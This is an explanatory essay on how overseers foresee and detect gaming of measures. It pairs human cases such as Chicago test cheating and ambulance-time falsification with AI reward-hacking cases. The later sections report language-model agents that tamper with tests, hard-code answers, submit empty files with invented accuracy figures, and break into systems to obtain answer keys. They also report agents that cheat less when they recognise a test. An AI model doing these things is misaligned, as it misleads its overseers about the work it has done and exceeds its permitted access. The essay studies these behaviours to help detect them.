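# Anticipating and recognizing gaming strategies no human would use

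## How institutions foresee and spot gaming by people

Gaming a measure means raising the score without delivering what the score stands for. A pupil might do this by copying a classmate's homework, and a factory manager by filling a quota with shoddy goods. Economists, auditors and scholars of public administration have written about such behavior for decades. AI systems do it too, and AI researchers usually call it reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a collection of around 60 cases. Anyone who sets a target for people or machines has an interest in predicting how it could be gamed and noticing when it is.

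Gaming arises because institutions can seldom measure the thing they want. A school district that wants children to learn measures test scores, and a health ministry that wants heart-attack patients to live measures how fast ambulances arrive. Such a stand-in is called a proxy. The overseer is the person or body that sets the measure and is responsible for catching gaming. An exploit is one particular way of gaming the measure, such as erasing a pupil's wrong answer and penciling in the right one. An AI system acts in an environment, which may be a simulated world or a software workspace. A session is one complete attempt at a task in that environment, with its full record. A grader scores the behavior in the session, and can be a simple rule, a set of software tests, a person or another model.

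Training ties that score to future behavior. A model's outputs depend on a large set of numbers called parameters, and Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe training as gradually adjusting these numbers to improve the result on an objective the designers have written down. In rough outline, when the objective is a reward, the system attempts a task many times with some variation, the grader scores each attempt, and the training program shifts the parameters so that the moves in high-scoring attempts become more likely. After enough rounds, high-scoring behavior dominates. These adjustments depend on the score, not the designers' intention, so an attempt that scored well by exploiting a flaw in the grader is reinforced as much as one that did the job. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded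 the height of the red block's bottom face; the arm learned to flip the red block over. Animals trained on rewards do similar things. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing in trash. The dolphin began hiding trash in a corner and tearing off small pieces to exchange for a fish each.

Anticipating an exploit means naming it, or at least its kind, before anyone uses it. Recognizing it means identifying it afterwards from the records or the results. An overseer can succeed at one and fail at the other. Anyone who watches the video of the flipped block recognizes the exploit at once, though the designers had not ruled it out. A tax office can know that some shopkeepers hide cash income and still be unable to tell which ones.

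### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In 1996 the Chicago public schools began attaching consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. Schools where fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached national norms in reading went on probation, and children in certain grades needed a minimum score to move up. Critics of high-stakes testing had long warned that teachers would drill for the test or neglect other subjects. In Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the economist Steven Levitt remarked that neither side of the debate had raised the possibility that teachers would cheat. This is a little surprising, because an investigation in Chicago had found evidence of cheating in the mid-1980s. It retested pupils at 23 suspect schools, chosen for signs such as frequent erasures and unnecessarily large orders of blank answer sheets, and they did much worse than pupils at 17 comparison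 schools.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, set out to measure how common it was. They had the answers that pupils in grades three to seven gave to every question from 1993 to 2000, more than 40,000 classroom-years of data, and they began by asking what a cheating teacher would leave behind. One trace lies in the scores. A forged gain reflects no learning, so the class should jump in one year and stall or fall back in the next. For each class they computed

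$$\text{SCORE} = g_t^2 + (1 - g_{t+1})^2$$

where $g_t$ is the class's percentile rank, from 0 to 1, for its average gain this year and $g_{t+1}$ is the rank of the same pupils' gain the year after. A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets about 1.71. If a talented teacher produced the jump and the pupils still gained at the 60th percentile afterwards, the figure is only 1.06.

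The other trace is in the answer sheets, which Jacob and Levitt examined by combining four measures. The first was the block of identical consecutive answers least likely to arise by chance, given how comparable pupils elsewhere answered. The second was how closely answers agreed across the class. The third was how unevenly that agreement was spread over the questions, since a teacher who changes answers to only some questions makes those questions stand out. The fourth compared pupils with others who had the same total score, to find classes that missed easy questions and got hard ones right.

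An honest classroom can show an extreme swing in scores or a suspicious pattern of answers, and any cutoff for "suspicious" is arbitrary. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked at how the two signs occur together. Up to roughly the 75th percentile of suspicious answers, the chance of an extreme score swing rises only slightly as the answers get odder, but at the far end it rises sharply. They extended the gentle slope from the middle of the range out to the end and counted the excess above it as cheating. This assumes that cheating increases both signs, that cheating classes would otherwise have looked like the rest, and that in honest classes the link between the signs is the same at the extremes as in the middle. Depending on the cutoffs, they estimated that between 3.4 and 5.6 percent of classrooms a year cheated on at least one of four tests, and they put the figure at 4 to 5 percent.

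That figure is probably a lower bound, because the method often missed moderate cheating when they tested it on real answer sheets they had altered themselves. It caught 4 percent of cases when they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, and a little under 60 percent when they corrected six for half the class. Ordinary test scores vary so much that modest tampering is hard to detect. The method rarely flagged honest teaching, though. When they simulated a good teacher who raised scores by the same six questions for half the class, it mistook the gains for cheating only 2 percent of the time.

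The best evidence came from a retest in spring 2002, when the district let researchers re-examine over 100 classrooms under controlled conditions a few weeks after the regular exam. Classes they had marked beforehand as the likeliest cheaters had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, about twice the city average. On the retest, that gain shrank to 12.6 points. Classes with big gains but answer sheets that didn't look suspicious had improved by 20.6 points, and they kept the whole gain. According to The Chicago Maroon, six teachers lost their jobs and three principals received reprimands.

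Jacob and Levitt also deliberately left out one behavior. In many classrooms, almost every pupil ended the test with a long run of the same letter, which suggests that teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to do so. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so this could only help. A teacher could call it sensible test strategy, though, and the two economists considered it different from changing wrong answers to right ones. They could easily see the behavior, but whether it counted as an exploit depended on what the test was for.

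### The eight-minute ambulance

England had a similar case with a much simpler signature. From 1996 the government wanted ambulance services, run by local bodies called trusts, to reach 75 percent of "category A" calls (possibly life-threatening emergencies) within eight minutes. Few managed it until 2002, when the target became part of the "star ratings", an annual public ranking that could get a chief executive fired. Three trusts met the target in 2000–2001, and by 2004–2005, 26 of 31 did.

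*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the recorded response times of two ambulance services with a target of eight minutes. In the honest service, the number of calls falls unevenly as the minutes pass, with nothing unusual at eight. The other has a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after, as one would expect if staff had changed times of eight and a half minutes to meet the target. The health inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, discovered such "corrections" at one service, then reanalyzed the data for the whole country and found them in about a third of trusts.

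In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) explain how the inspectors tested for a break in the curve. The inspectors fitted a trend to the calls with recorded response times between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared that with the actual number. In most of the trusts where they judged the break significant, the actual number fell outside the range that the trend would produce 95 times in 100. The shape of the curve also helped to clear people of gaming. One trust had spikes at every whole minute because its recording system was poor and staff rounded entries by hand.

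Bevan and Hamblin report that even the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's figure by at most 6 percent, against reported improvements of up to 20 percent since 1999. By that estimate, most of the progress was real. Bevan and Hood are less sure, with good reason, because the spike is evidence of only one exploit. Each trust decided what counted as category A, and the share of emergency calls put there ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms classified or reclassified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time. That kind of gaming doesn't produce a spike at eight minutes, and inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

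More came out in 2006 after whistle-blowers at one trust went to the health service's counter-fraud office. An audit found that six of the 31 trusts had misrecorded their response times. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's urgency after the job was done. A separate audit found that control-room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls by hand between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectorate had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service had changed leaders at least twice since.

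Ambulance services kept finding new ways to meet the target. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes services sending several vehicles to the same call to be sure that one arrived in time, so one in four vehicles turned back before getting there. A test for rewritten times would not detect this, because no record is falsified.

### What detection relies on

The Chicago and ambulance inquiries worked as well as they did because the overseers understood the motives of the people they were investigating and knew roughly what those people could do. It also helped that colleagues saw some of the gaming and sometimes reported it, and that most of it was crude because gaming took effort.

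Knowing people's motives helps institutions foresee gaming. Jacob and Levitt could predict where cheating would grow by asking who stood to lose. After the probation policy came in, a classroom one standard deviation below average in achievement became 0.43 percentage points more likely to cheat, on a base rate of 1.1 percent, while classrooms as far above average showed no significant change. Bevan and Hood sort health care providers by character. "Saints" report their own failings, and "honest triers" do not hide theirs but do not volunteer them either. "Reactive gamers" share the overseer's goals but game the target when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. Overseers can make such distinctions, and guess how a new target will shift people from one group to another, because they know the fear of dismissal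 and the wish to look good from their own experience. A machine under training may have no comparable motives for them to reconstruct. The pressure toward a higher score applies everywhere the score can rise, including places where no person would have a reason to look.

People who oversee others can also draw on lists of known gaming strategies. Bevan and Hood identify three from the roughly 60 years in which the Soviet Union ran its industry on targets. Managers held back output so that next year's target would not rise, units already above a threshold let their performance slide down to it, and everyone sacrificed what the plan did not count, usually quality. Bevan and Hood found at least some evidence of all three in English health care decades later. Fraud examiners use the "Fraud Tree", which divides fraud into theft or misuse of assets, corruption, and false financial statements, and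 then into specific schemes such as ghost employees and forged endorsements.

Lists of known tricks miss some kinds of gaming. Hospitals with a target for emergency department waits kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure they could see them in time. Others met a target for admission to a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Jacob and Levitt cite research on schools that fed pupils more calories on test days, and they doubt that anyone can anticipate every way of gaming an incentive scheme. Tax law's fallback for unlisted tricks is the general anti-avoidance rule, which targets a scheme's purpose. Still, a hospital manager who hears about the trolleys understands immediately how the trick worked. Krakovna and colleagues describe a harder case in machines, where the exploit depends on a false assumption about the software or simulated physics that the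 designer never consciously made.

This dependence on colleagues is clearest in fraud statistics. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the newest report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that the professional body's members investigated in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, followed by internal audit with 15 percent and management review with 13 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since the first in 1996. These figures cover only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows how the undetected ones would divide. Nor are tips especially quick, since the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone caught it. But they expose things that no auditor thought to test for, because the person reporting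 can notice that something is wrong without knowing how the exploit works. Bevan and Hood add that inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely finish a visit without a useful tip-off from staff. An AI system in training has no co-workers to report it unless someone builds a substitute.

Effort is perhaps the least noticed of these conditions. Jacob and Levitt could search for blocks of identical answers because altering the same run of questions for many pupils is the quickest way to cheat. Spreading the changes around at random would have made a teacher harder to catch. In their simulations of a teacher correcting six answers for half the class, this reduced the detection rate from nearly 60 percent to 34 percent. In Wiltshire, staff changed records one by one, around 40 a month. Each attempt takes a person time and carries some risk of exposure, so people try few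 tricks and stay with one that works. Classrooms that cheated on exactly one other subject were about ten times as likely to cheat on a given test as those that cheated on none. A training run can make an enormous number of attempts with little effort for each, and Krakovna and colleagues note that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

People hide their gaming more carefully once they know what the overseer is looking for. Bevan and Hood illustrate this with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. They argue that if he had known the thresholds while he was in practice, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below them. The Chicago method has the same weakness, and so would a search for statistical oddities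 in an AI system's training records if the results fed back into training.

### Backdated stock options

Shared motives and a familiar range of tricks are not always enough for overseers to foresee gaming. Overseers did not foresee the backdating of stock options, although the motive was money and the technique was to put a false date on a document. An option gives an executive the right to buy company shares later at a fixed price, generally the market price on the day of the grant, so the executive profits only if the shares rise from there. Suppose the shares stand at $20 today and stood at $15 a month ago. If the company writes last month's date on today's grant, the executive immediately has a gain of $5 a share.

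From 1997 onward, several studies found that share prices did unusually well just after executives received options, and some also found that prices had done unusually badly just before. For years, financial economists looked for an explanation among the moves they considered possible. Boards might have granted options when they knew good news was coming, or executives might have held back good news until after the grant. These explanations were sensible, but they assumed that the recorded grant date was correct.

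Lie (2005), in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards*, found that the part of a share's return that follows the overall market was unusually low before unscheduled awards and unusually high after them. Inside knowledge could explain unusual returns specific to the company, but to time awards around market movements, executives would have needed an extraordinary ability to forecast the whole stock market. It was much more likely that someone had picked at least some of the dates afterwards, once the prices were known. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, attributed most of the pattern to backdating.

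About eight years passed between the first observation of the anomaly and its recognition as backdating, even though backdating is a simple trick. Colleagues did not expose it sooner, although someone had to prepare the paperwork. It was finally exposed by a statistical test for results that no executive, honest or merely cunning, could have achieved without backdating. Human foresight is therefore only a partial baseline for judging how well designers foresee the exploits of machines. It is good at anticipating exploits that somebody has already written down, much less reliable for new ones, and can fail even when gamer and overseer think alike. Once the exploit was identified, the remedy was simple. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Reports on Stock Options Backdating* lists, among its policy options, requiring companies to file each grant on the day they make it.

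## Sorting machine exploits by what it would take to foresee them

People who see a machine's exploit for the first time often say that no human would do such a thing. They could mean that no person would think of it, or that no person could carry it out because it takes inhuman precision or patience, or access to something hidden from view. They could also mean only that no person would want the result, though anyone could think of the trick and perform it.

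How a designer can foresee an exploit depends on why no human would use it. If people don't want the result, the designer has to set aside their own tastes and ask what would earn the most points. If people can't perform the exploit, the designer has to remember that a machine has different limits from a human player. An exploit is impossible to foresee only if nobody would think of it, and this seems to be less common than it appears from the stories, since in most of the famous cases somebody already knew the fact that made the exploit possible.

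*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems surprising their makers, many told by researchers who were there. The collection can't show how often designers are surprised, since people don't write anecdotes about exploits they foresaw and prevented. But the stories are detailed enough to examine, case by case, what the designer assumed and who could have known the assumption was wrong.

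### Scoring rules

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent (an AI system that acts in an environment) to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, with the game's score as the reward. They later wrote that they had assumed the score reflected the informal goal of finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

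Anyone who knew that the targets reappeared and had looked at a map of the course could have worked out this exploit. It also isn't hard to perform. People who played the arcade game Asteroids for high scores around 1980 did something similar, leaving one rock adrift while they shot flying saucers for points. But most people who play a racing game want to win, and would find circling dull. The score had been a fair guide to good play because human players already cared about the race, and the designers didn't notice how much they were relying on that.

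The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test of teamwork between agents, had a similar weakness. Its designers wanted the agents to defeat an enemy army in the war game StarCraft II, and rewarded them for damage to the enemy's health or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. Agents fighting the Protoss learned to hold off killing a unit, let its shields recover and then hit it again. The designers had assumed that damage would accumulate until the enemy was defeated, but any regular StarCraft player could have told them about the shields. Like the Mississippi dolphin that tore its trash into small pieces, the agents had discovered that a handler who rewards each step toward a goal can end up rewarding the same step many times.

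There is a mathematical test for this weakness. Designers often add small rewards for intermediate progress, called shaping rewards, because an agent that earns something only at the finish may never get there by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping rewards can change which behavior is best unless they are "potential-based". To build a reward of this type, the designer gives every situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and sets the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ at the difference between the two. Leaving aside the discount that many training methods apply to later rewards, this is

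$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If an agent passes through the situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the intermediate values cancel and its bonuses add up to $\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, so an agent that ends where it began earns no net bonus. The boat's reward fails this test because each lap of the lagoon earned points for three targets with no deduction. The StarCraft reward would have passed if the agents had lost as much when a shield regrew as they gained by knocking it down. A designer who asks whether an agent can collect the same reward twice would catch both exploits without guessing how the agent would do so.

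Even when researchers know a type of exploit, they can miss an instance of it. The programmer Whidden wanted an agent to explore Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent left the first room, went outdoors and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing slightly new images. Researchers had described this trap years earlier as the "noisy TV" problem, after an imaginary agent that seeks novelty and never stops watching a TV full of static. Whidden had assumed that a new picture meant a new place, a mistake nobody watching the town on a screen would make, because people hardly notice moving water.

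### Simulators

In other cases the score measures the goal well enough, and the flaw is in the simulated world. Dharna and colleagues explain that designers leave many constraints unwritten because human players would respect them through common sense and physical intuition. An agent has to obey only the constraints the designers programmed.

OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. A person couldn't do this, because someone standing on a box has nothing to push against, but the simulated agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders also found a bug: if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could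 no longer use it. The researchers had assumed that walls would hold and that moving required a floor. Whoever programmed the agents' movement could have known that it didn't require a floor, but would still have had to connect that detail with boxes, ramps and a team that had to get past a wall. The researchers fixed several such exploits one after another.

The case of a simulated walking robot depends on a smaller assumption. Tasks of this kind usually end the attempt when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed that rule to see what would happen under a training method that collects as many different gaits as possible. They classified gaits by the proportion of time each foot spent on the ground, and thought a value of zero made no sense for a walker. The robot immediately fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, holding its torso and hands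 in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground.

No adult would choose to travel this way, but some babies shuffle along on their bottoms before they can walk. There was also a precedent in robotics, a 2015 experiment in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet. Someone who remembered that result would have been less sure that zero was impossible. The usual height rule would have prevented the hip-gliding, but designers mainly use it to save computing time and make learning steadier. Removing a rule can therefore allow exploits that nobody knew it was preventing.

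Early agents in the StarCraft challenge learned to avoid fighting by running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Control of the army then passed back to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was a fairly competent fighter. The agents' rewards were going up, and the researchers thought training was progressing as planned until they looked at the behavior. They had assumed that the agents would command their units for the whole battle. Someone who knew how the training software connected to the game could have corrected them. Even without knowing about the boundary, a designer could have asked who else was able to do the agents' work, since a pupil who gets an older brother to write an essay is using the same strategy.

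The hardest simulator exploit to foresee came from a simulator that nobody had programmed by hand. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a learned copy of the game, called a world model. One neural network compressed each frame into a short code, and another learned to predict the next code from the current one. The agent practiced entirely on these predictions. In some attempts its movements kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs and put out those that started to form, which is impossible in Doom itself.

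A human player could not have used the same method, because the agent had access to the predicting network's internal state, while a player sees only the screen. A programmer could not have pointed to a faulty line of code either, since there wasn't one. But Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation applies to learned simulators generally. A strategy can look good in the model and fail in the real game because it leads to situations unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. An expert on such networks could have predicted that such a strategy existed, though probably not that it would involve putting out fireballs. Learned graders, which are also trained models, have the same weakness.

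### Physical surroundings

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on their attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles a second. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests many designs, keeps those that score best, varies them at random and tests again. They left out capacitors, the components that usually set the timing, to force an unusual solution. The score rewarded any measurable signal, then a frequency close to the target, then steadiness.

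One circuit scored almost perfectly, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It turned out to be a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were steady enough to pass because the scoring covered only two milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

Bird and Layzell had assumed that the circuit itself would generate any signal it put out, and that two milliseconds would be enough to recognize a steady one. An electronics engineer might have questioned both assumptions, because stray signals are common in laboratories. The engineer would have been much less likely to suggest a radio as a way to cheat at making an oscillator. A circuit that stops working when someone switches off the computer next to it would be useless to a customer, so people have no reason to think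 of it.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a case in which physicists on the project already had the missing knowledge. A tokamak is a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. When a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center first trained a neural network to control one, it amazed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds. But it used coils intended for another purpose, which put great mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, said that a human would never have used those coils because people knew it was a bad idea mechanically. The physicists asked the team not to do it again. They could have named the danger in advance if someone had asked which controls an operator must leave alone, but it was so obvious to them that nobody had written it down.

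### The search-space argument

These cases suggest a general argument that designer foresight is bound to fail. Let $H$ be the set of behaviors a designer has imagined, and $E$ the set of all behaviors that the environment permits, including those that depend on bugs. The designer chooses a score $S$ and checks, usually by intuition, that the best-scoring behavior in $H$ is the one they want. An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for high scores, isn't confined to $H$. If

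$$\max_{b \in E} S(b) > \max_{b \in H} S(b)$$

then a sufficiently thorough search will end at a behavior the designer never considered. Nobody can rule this out by inspection, because $E$ depends on every detail of the software and hardware, and no one has a list of what it contains.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a behavior an unforeseen maximum. In his example, programmers reward an AI for producing smiles and expect it to make people happy, but it could produce far more smiles by filling the world with microscopic smiley faces. He thinks people miss such options partly because they mostly come up with ways to reach a goal that they would find acceptable, so an option they would hate may never occur to them. The radio receiver and the burning boat fit this explanation well.

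Bruce Schneier, a security expert, applied similar reasoning to laws and markets in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He expects AI systems to find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules because they will consider kinds of solutions that people would not. One of his examples is Volkswagen, whose engineers knowingly cheated by programming cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Schneier argues that an AI system told to maximize engine performance and pass the test could arrive at the same design without understanding that it was cheating.

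Designers can't list every exploit, as the argument says, but naming the kind of exploit can be enough to foresee it. Asking "can the agent collect this reward twice?" covers a large part of $E$ without describing the behaviors in it. Real training is also a limited search that starts from what the agent already does, so it may not find an exploit that takes a long sequence of unrewarded steps.

That protection weakens as agents improve. In one task in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, the agent has to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. Earlier agents often failed. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained one with extra rewards based on a language model's sense of what progress in NetHack looks like, and it succeeded 40 percent of the time. They then found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called the yellow mold and ate it, which causes hallucinations.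 A hallucinating character sees every monster change at random into others, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The software counted this as success because it checked only how the monster appeared on screen. The flaw was not new, but the agents other researchers had tested were apparently too weak to find it. An experienced NetHack player could have identified it at once if asked when the Oracle's symbol might appear without the Oracle.

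Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, also show that humans can search a program for what it permits. Many spend years looking for glitches. In Super Mario 64, they found that the game limits Mario's speed when he long-jumps forwards but not backwards, so a player can build up enough speed on a staircase to pass through barriers. In Super Mario World, players can arrange objects and movements so that the console reads them as program instructions and skips to the closing credits. Both tricks are at least as strange as surfing on a box. Enthusiasts also make "tool-assisted" runs, in which a person thinks of the exploit but uses software to work out and enter the button presses frame by frame, because no hand could perform them reliably.

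So some people do think of such things, but speedrunners are in a very different position from designers. They have the finished game, they can pool thousands of hours of play, and they are delighted when something breaks. They also find most glitches by trying things, and rarely by reasoning in advance about what the programmers got wrong. Their success is evidence that people can find inhuman-looking exploits by searching for them, but much weaker evidence that a designer can foresee them by thinking.

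### Exploits after training on human data

Most of the agents described so far began with no knowledge of human behavior. Large language models, by contrast, learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including computer code, before being trained with rewards. We might expect their exploits to be more human, because the search starts from things that people do and write about.

The most familiar exploits of coding agents support this. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set up programming problems in which an agent could easily cheat by editing the test files or hard-coding the answers. For example, if a test checks whether a program can sort the list 3, 1, 2, an agent can hard-code the answer by writing a program that returns 1, 2, 3 for that list and does nothing useful with any other, as a lazy student might well do.

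*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts exploits by language-model agents into six categories, most of which have an obvious human counterpart. Agents copied answers from files they weren't meant to use, altered the software that checked them, forged the results of steps they had skipped, met requirements in form but not in substance, wrote solutions that worked only on the visible tests, or tried to break the grading. In one session, an agent had to build and evaluate a statistical model in five steps. It read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with plausible accuracy figures. Any auditor would recognize the similarity to payroll fraud, where a company's records list an employee who doesn't exist. In 72 percent of the episodes, the agent's written reasoning included an explicit justification, and in this one the agent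 cited a lack of time.

Excuses like that don't show that an agent sees its behavior as a person would, even if they sound human. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat in security tests, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Often they said the behavior was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Instructions didn't help much in an earlier experiment by the testing organization METR, reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). In mid-2025 a model gamed a task in 80 percent of attempts. It still did so in 70 percent when the prompt told it not to reward hack, and in 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

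Training on human data also didn't prevent an exploit unlike human play in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. OpenAI trained an agent to imitate videos of people playing, then rewarded it for obtaining certain items. Dharna and colleagues describe the glitch it found. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being made. The game doesn't let the player use this item, but the reward software counted it. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table it didn't have, and then couldn't make the pickaxe that requires one.

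A human player might stumble on the glitch but would have no reason to repeat it, because a phantom table is worthless. The researchers had assumed that the player could use any item in the inventory. A second version of the agent, trained further on videos of only the first few minutes of play, didn't exploit the glitch. The researchers thought this was because it had a stronger habit of making tools properly. If they are right, human data makes exploits less likely when it makes the intended route easy to find, and broad exposure to human behavior isn't enough. However, this evidence comes from training on videos and may not carry over exactly to models trained on text.

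An exploit by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is also hard to classify, because the idea was a human one but few people could have carried it out. In early 2026 Anthropic was testing the model on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require extensive web searching. Rogero recounts that the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failures. Students have always tried to get exam answers in advance, but few could identify an exam from its questions alone and then decode the answers. The test's designers had assumed that encoding the answers would keep them out of reach of someone searching for facts.

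In July 2026, OpenAI models went much further and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Again, stealing the answers is an old idea, but the designers had underestimated how far a model could go to do it. Training on human writing seems to have made the aims of exploits easier to guess. It has also taught models a lot about software, so someone who foresees the aim may still not foresee the method.

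### How common reward hacking is

The broadest recent measurement is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. The table takes its figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch, and the rest from Gray Swan's site.

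| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are so large that no single figure describes how often AI systems cheat. A new model isn't necessarily honest either, since Gray Swan published its results for Gemini 4 Hydrogen only in November. Gray Swan also defines cheating fairly broadly. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad work, but it is closer to overstepping a boundary than to hard-coding the answer to a test.

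Only a few months earlier, the figures for the leading laboratories looked worse. In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. AISI found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined in its security tests. The rates ran from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Thaman's tests of 13 older models produced rates between zero and 13.9 percent. These studies used different tasks and definitions of cheating, so they can't establish how much of the apparent improvement is real. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more, because the studies Rogero compares disagree.

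The same model can also score very differently on two tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of situations that tempt a model to cheat. The Opus rate is roughly seven times Gray Swan's figure. In one situation, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made hardly any difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53).

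Those experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they raise the possibility that some of the newest scores are low because the model recognized the test. In a separate coding task with known flaws, Fable did exploit the grader, and peralice's impression was that it took advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a low rate may hold only when the model can find an honest solution.

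Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94 percent cheated. Even when the record showed that a reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent went on to cheat. A designer who has tested agents one at a time may therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a group, where a single unforeseen exploit can become the normal way of working.

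## Testing the grader with answers that deserve nothing

A designer who can't predict how an agent might cheat can still test whether a grader gives undeserved marks. They can submit work that plainly deserves nothing, such as an empty file, the same answer to every question, random guesses or meaningless text, and check the score. If an empty file earns half marks, the grader is faulty, whether or not any agent ever exploits the fault.

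People who oversee human workers have less need to test their grading with worthless answers. A supervisor will soon confront a clerk who hands in blank forms all week, so blank forms rarely reach the official statistics. In a training run, nobody reads most of the submissions, and if a blank one scores well, training makes the model more likely to submit another.

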